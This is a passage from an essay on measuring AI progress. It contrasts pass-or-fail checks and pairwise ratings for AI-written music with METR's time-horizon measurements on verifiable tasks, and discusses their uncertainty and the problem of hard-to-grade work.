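
The author also argues that the task would have looked impossible to verify in 2023 because the attempts were so poor that a check could barely tell them apart, rather than because of the nature of the task. However, the experiment covers only one task, and the published paper already defined success. Somebody could have written the same 14 requirements in 2023.

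The warning about pass-or-fail questions also applies to music. Imagine that an AI system starts 200 rating points behind professional songwriters and gains 50 points a year. If researchers asked each year whether most listeners preferred the AI's songs, the answer would be no for four years, even as the share who preferred them rose from 24 percent to 30, 36, 43 and finally 50. Pairwise comparisons can therefore show gradual progress without any list of requirements.

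The claim about verification is much less convincing for music. Better programs were easier to tell apart with the list, and a program that met all 14 requirements was finished. Better tunes are harder to tell apart, because simple checks work best on bad attempts, such as the computer-written melodies in the Hanover experiment that ended in the wrong key. Trained and untrained listeners rated those melodies alike. Once every tune ends in the right key, that check can't distinguish between them, and listeners have to judge the differences they are most likely to disagree about.

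People have had Bach's music for three centuries, and no one has drawn up a list of requirements that all great music meets and all dull music fails, so a shortage of good music can't be the reason we lack one. A defender of the argument could reply that the right list may still become obvious once systems write better music. That can't be ruled out, and critics do sometimes learn to name a fault they could previously only sense.

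### Trends on tasks with answers

The best-known chart of AI progress has a scale that music lacks. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, measured how long skilled people took to complete tasks and then gave the same tasks to models. A model's *50 percent time horizon* is the length of task, in human time, at which it succeeds half the time. The standard calculation assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time t:

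chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b log₂ t))

The model's chance of success is one half when a = b log₂ t, so the horizon is 2^(a/b). If t is in minutes, a is 5 and b is 1, the horizon is 2⁵, or 32 minutes. The model then succeeds at 27 percent of tasks twice that long.

Time horizons on METR's original chart doubled about every four months, or grew roughly eightfold each year, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. A model's horizon in hours doesn't change when another model is added to the comparison, unlike a rating in Mazur's pool.

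Even this scale has faults. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that models had nearly exhausted METR's earlier tasks by March. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but the margin of error ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR responded by adding longer tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent under each treatment it tested. However, a consistent error in those human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

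Equal multiples of time can also be unequal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* makes the broader point that a benchmark may show which model is better without showing how much better it is. The same caution applies to rating points for songs.

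A larger gap comes from the tasks that tests leave out. A LessWrong post on benchmarking argues that designers omit work that is hard to grade, and that long projects contain more of it. Suppose a model succeeds at 80 percent of easily graded tasks and 30 percent of hard-to-grade ones. If real work is split evenly between the two, the model succeeds 55 percent of the time, but a benchmark in which only a tenth of the tasks are hard to grade would give 75 percent. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up around 2024, but similarly warns that it may not have done so on tasks that are harder to verify.

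METR has begun to test some of those tasks. Newsroom America reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then scored. They found none of the designs useful, but rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were "clearly below" it. Asking only whether the designs were useful would have missed this progress, though the labels don't show how large it is. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

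Writing a song takes a person a measurable amount of time, just as writing a program does. A songwriter may need three hours. But there is no agreed standard for when a model has succeeded at writing a song, so there is no success rate to plot against the hours. For office work, the LessWrong post suggests asking people who have just finished a job whether a model's version could replace their own. Because they already know the job, each verdict should take less than 5 percent of the time the work took. A composer who had just finished the music for an advertisement could judge an AI's attempt at the same brief nearly as quickly, but the client might choose differently.
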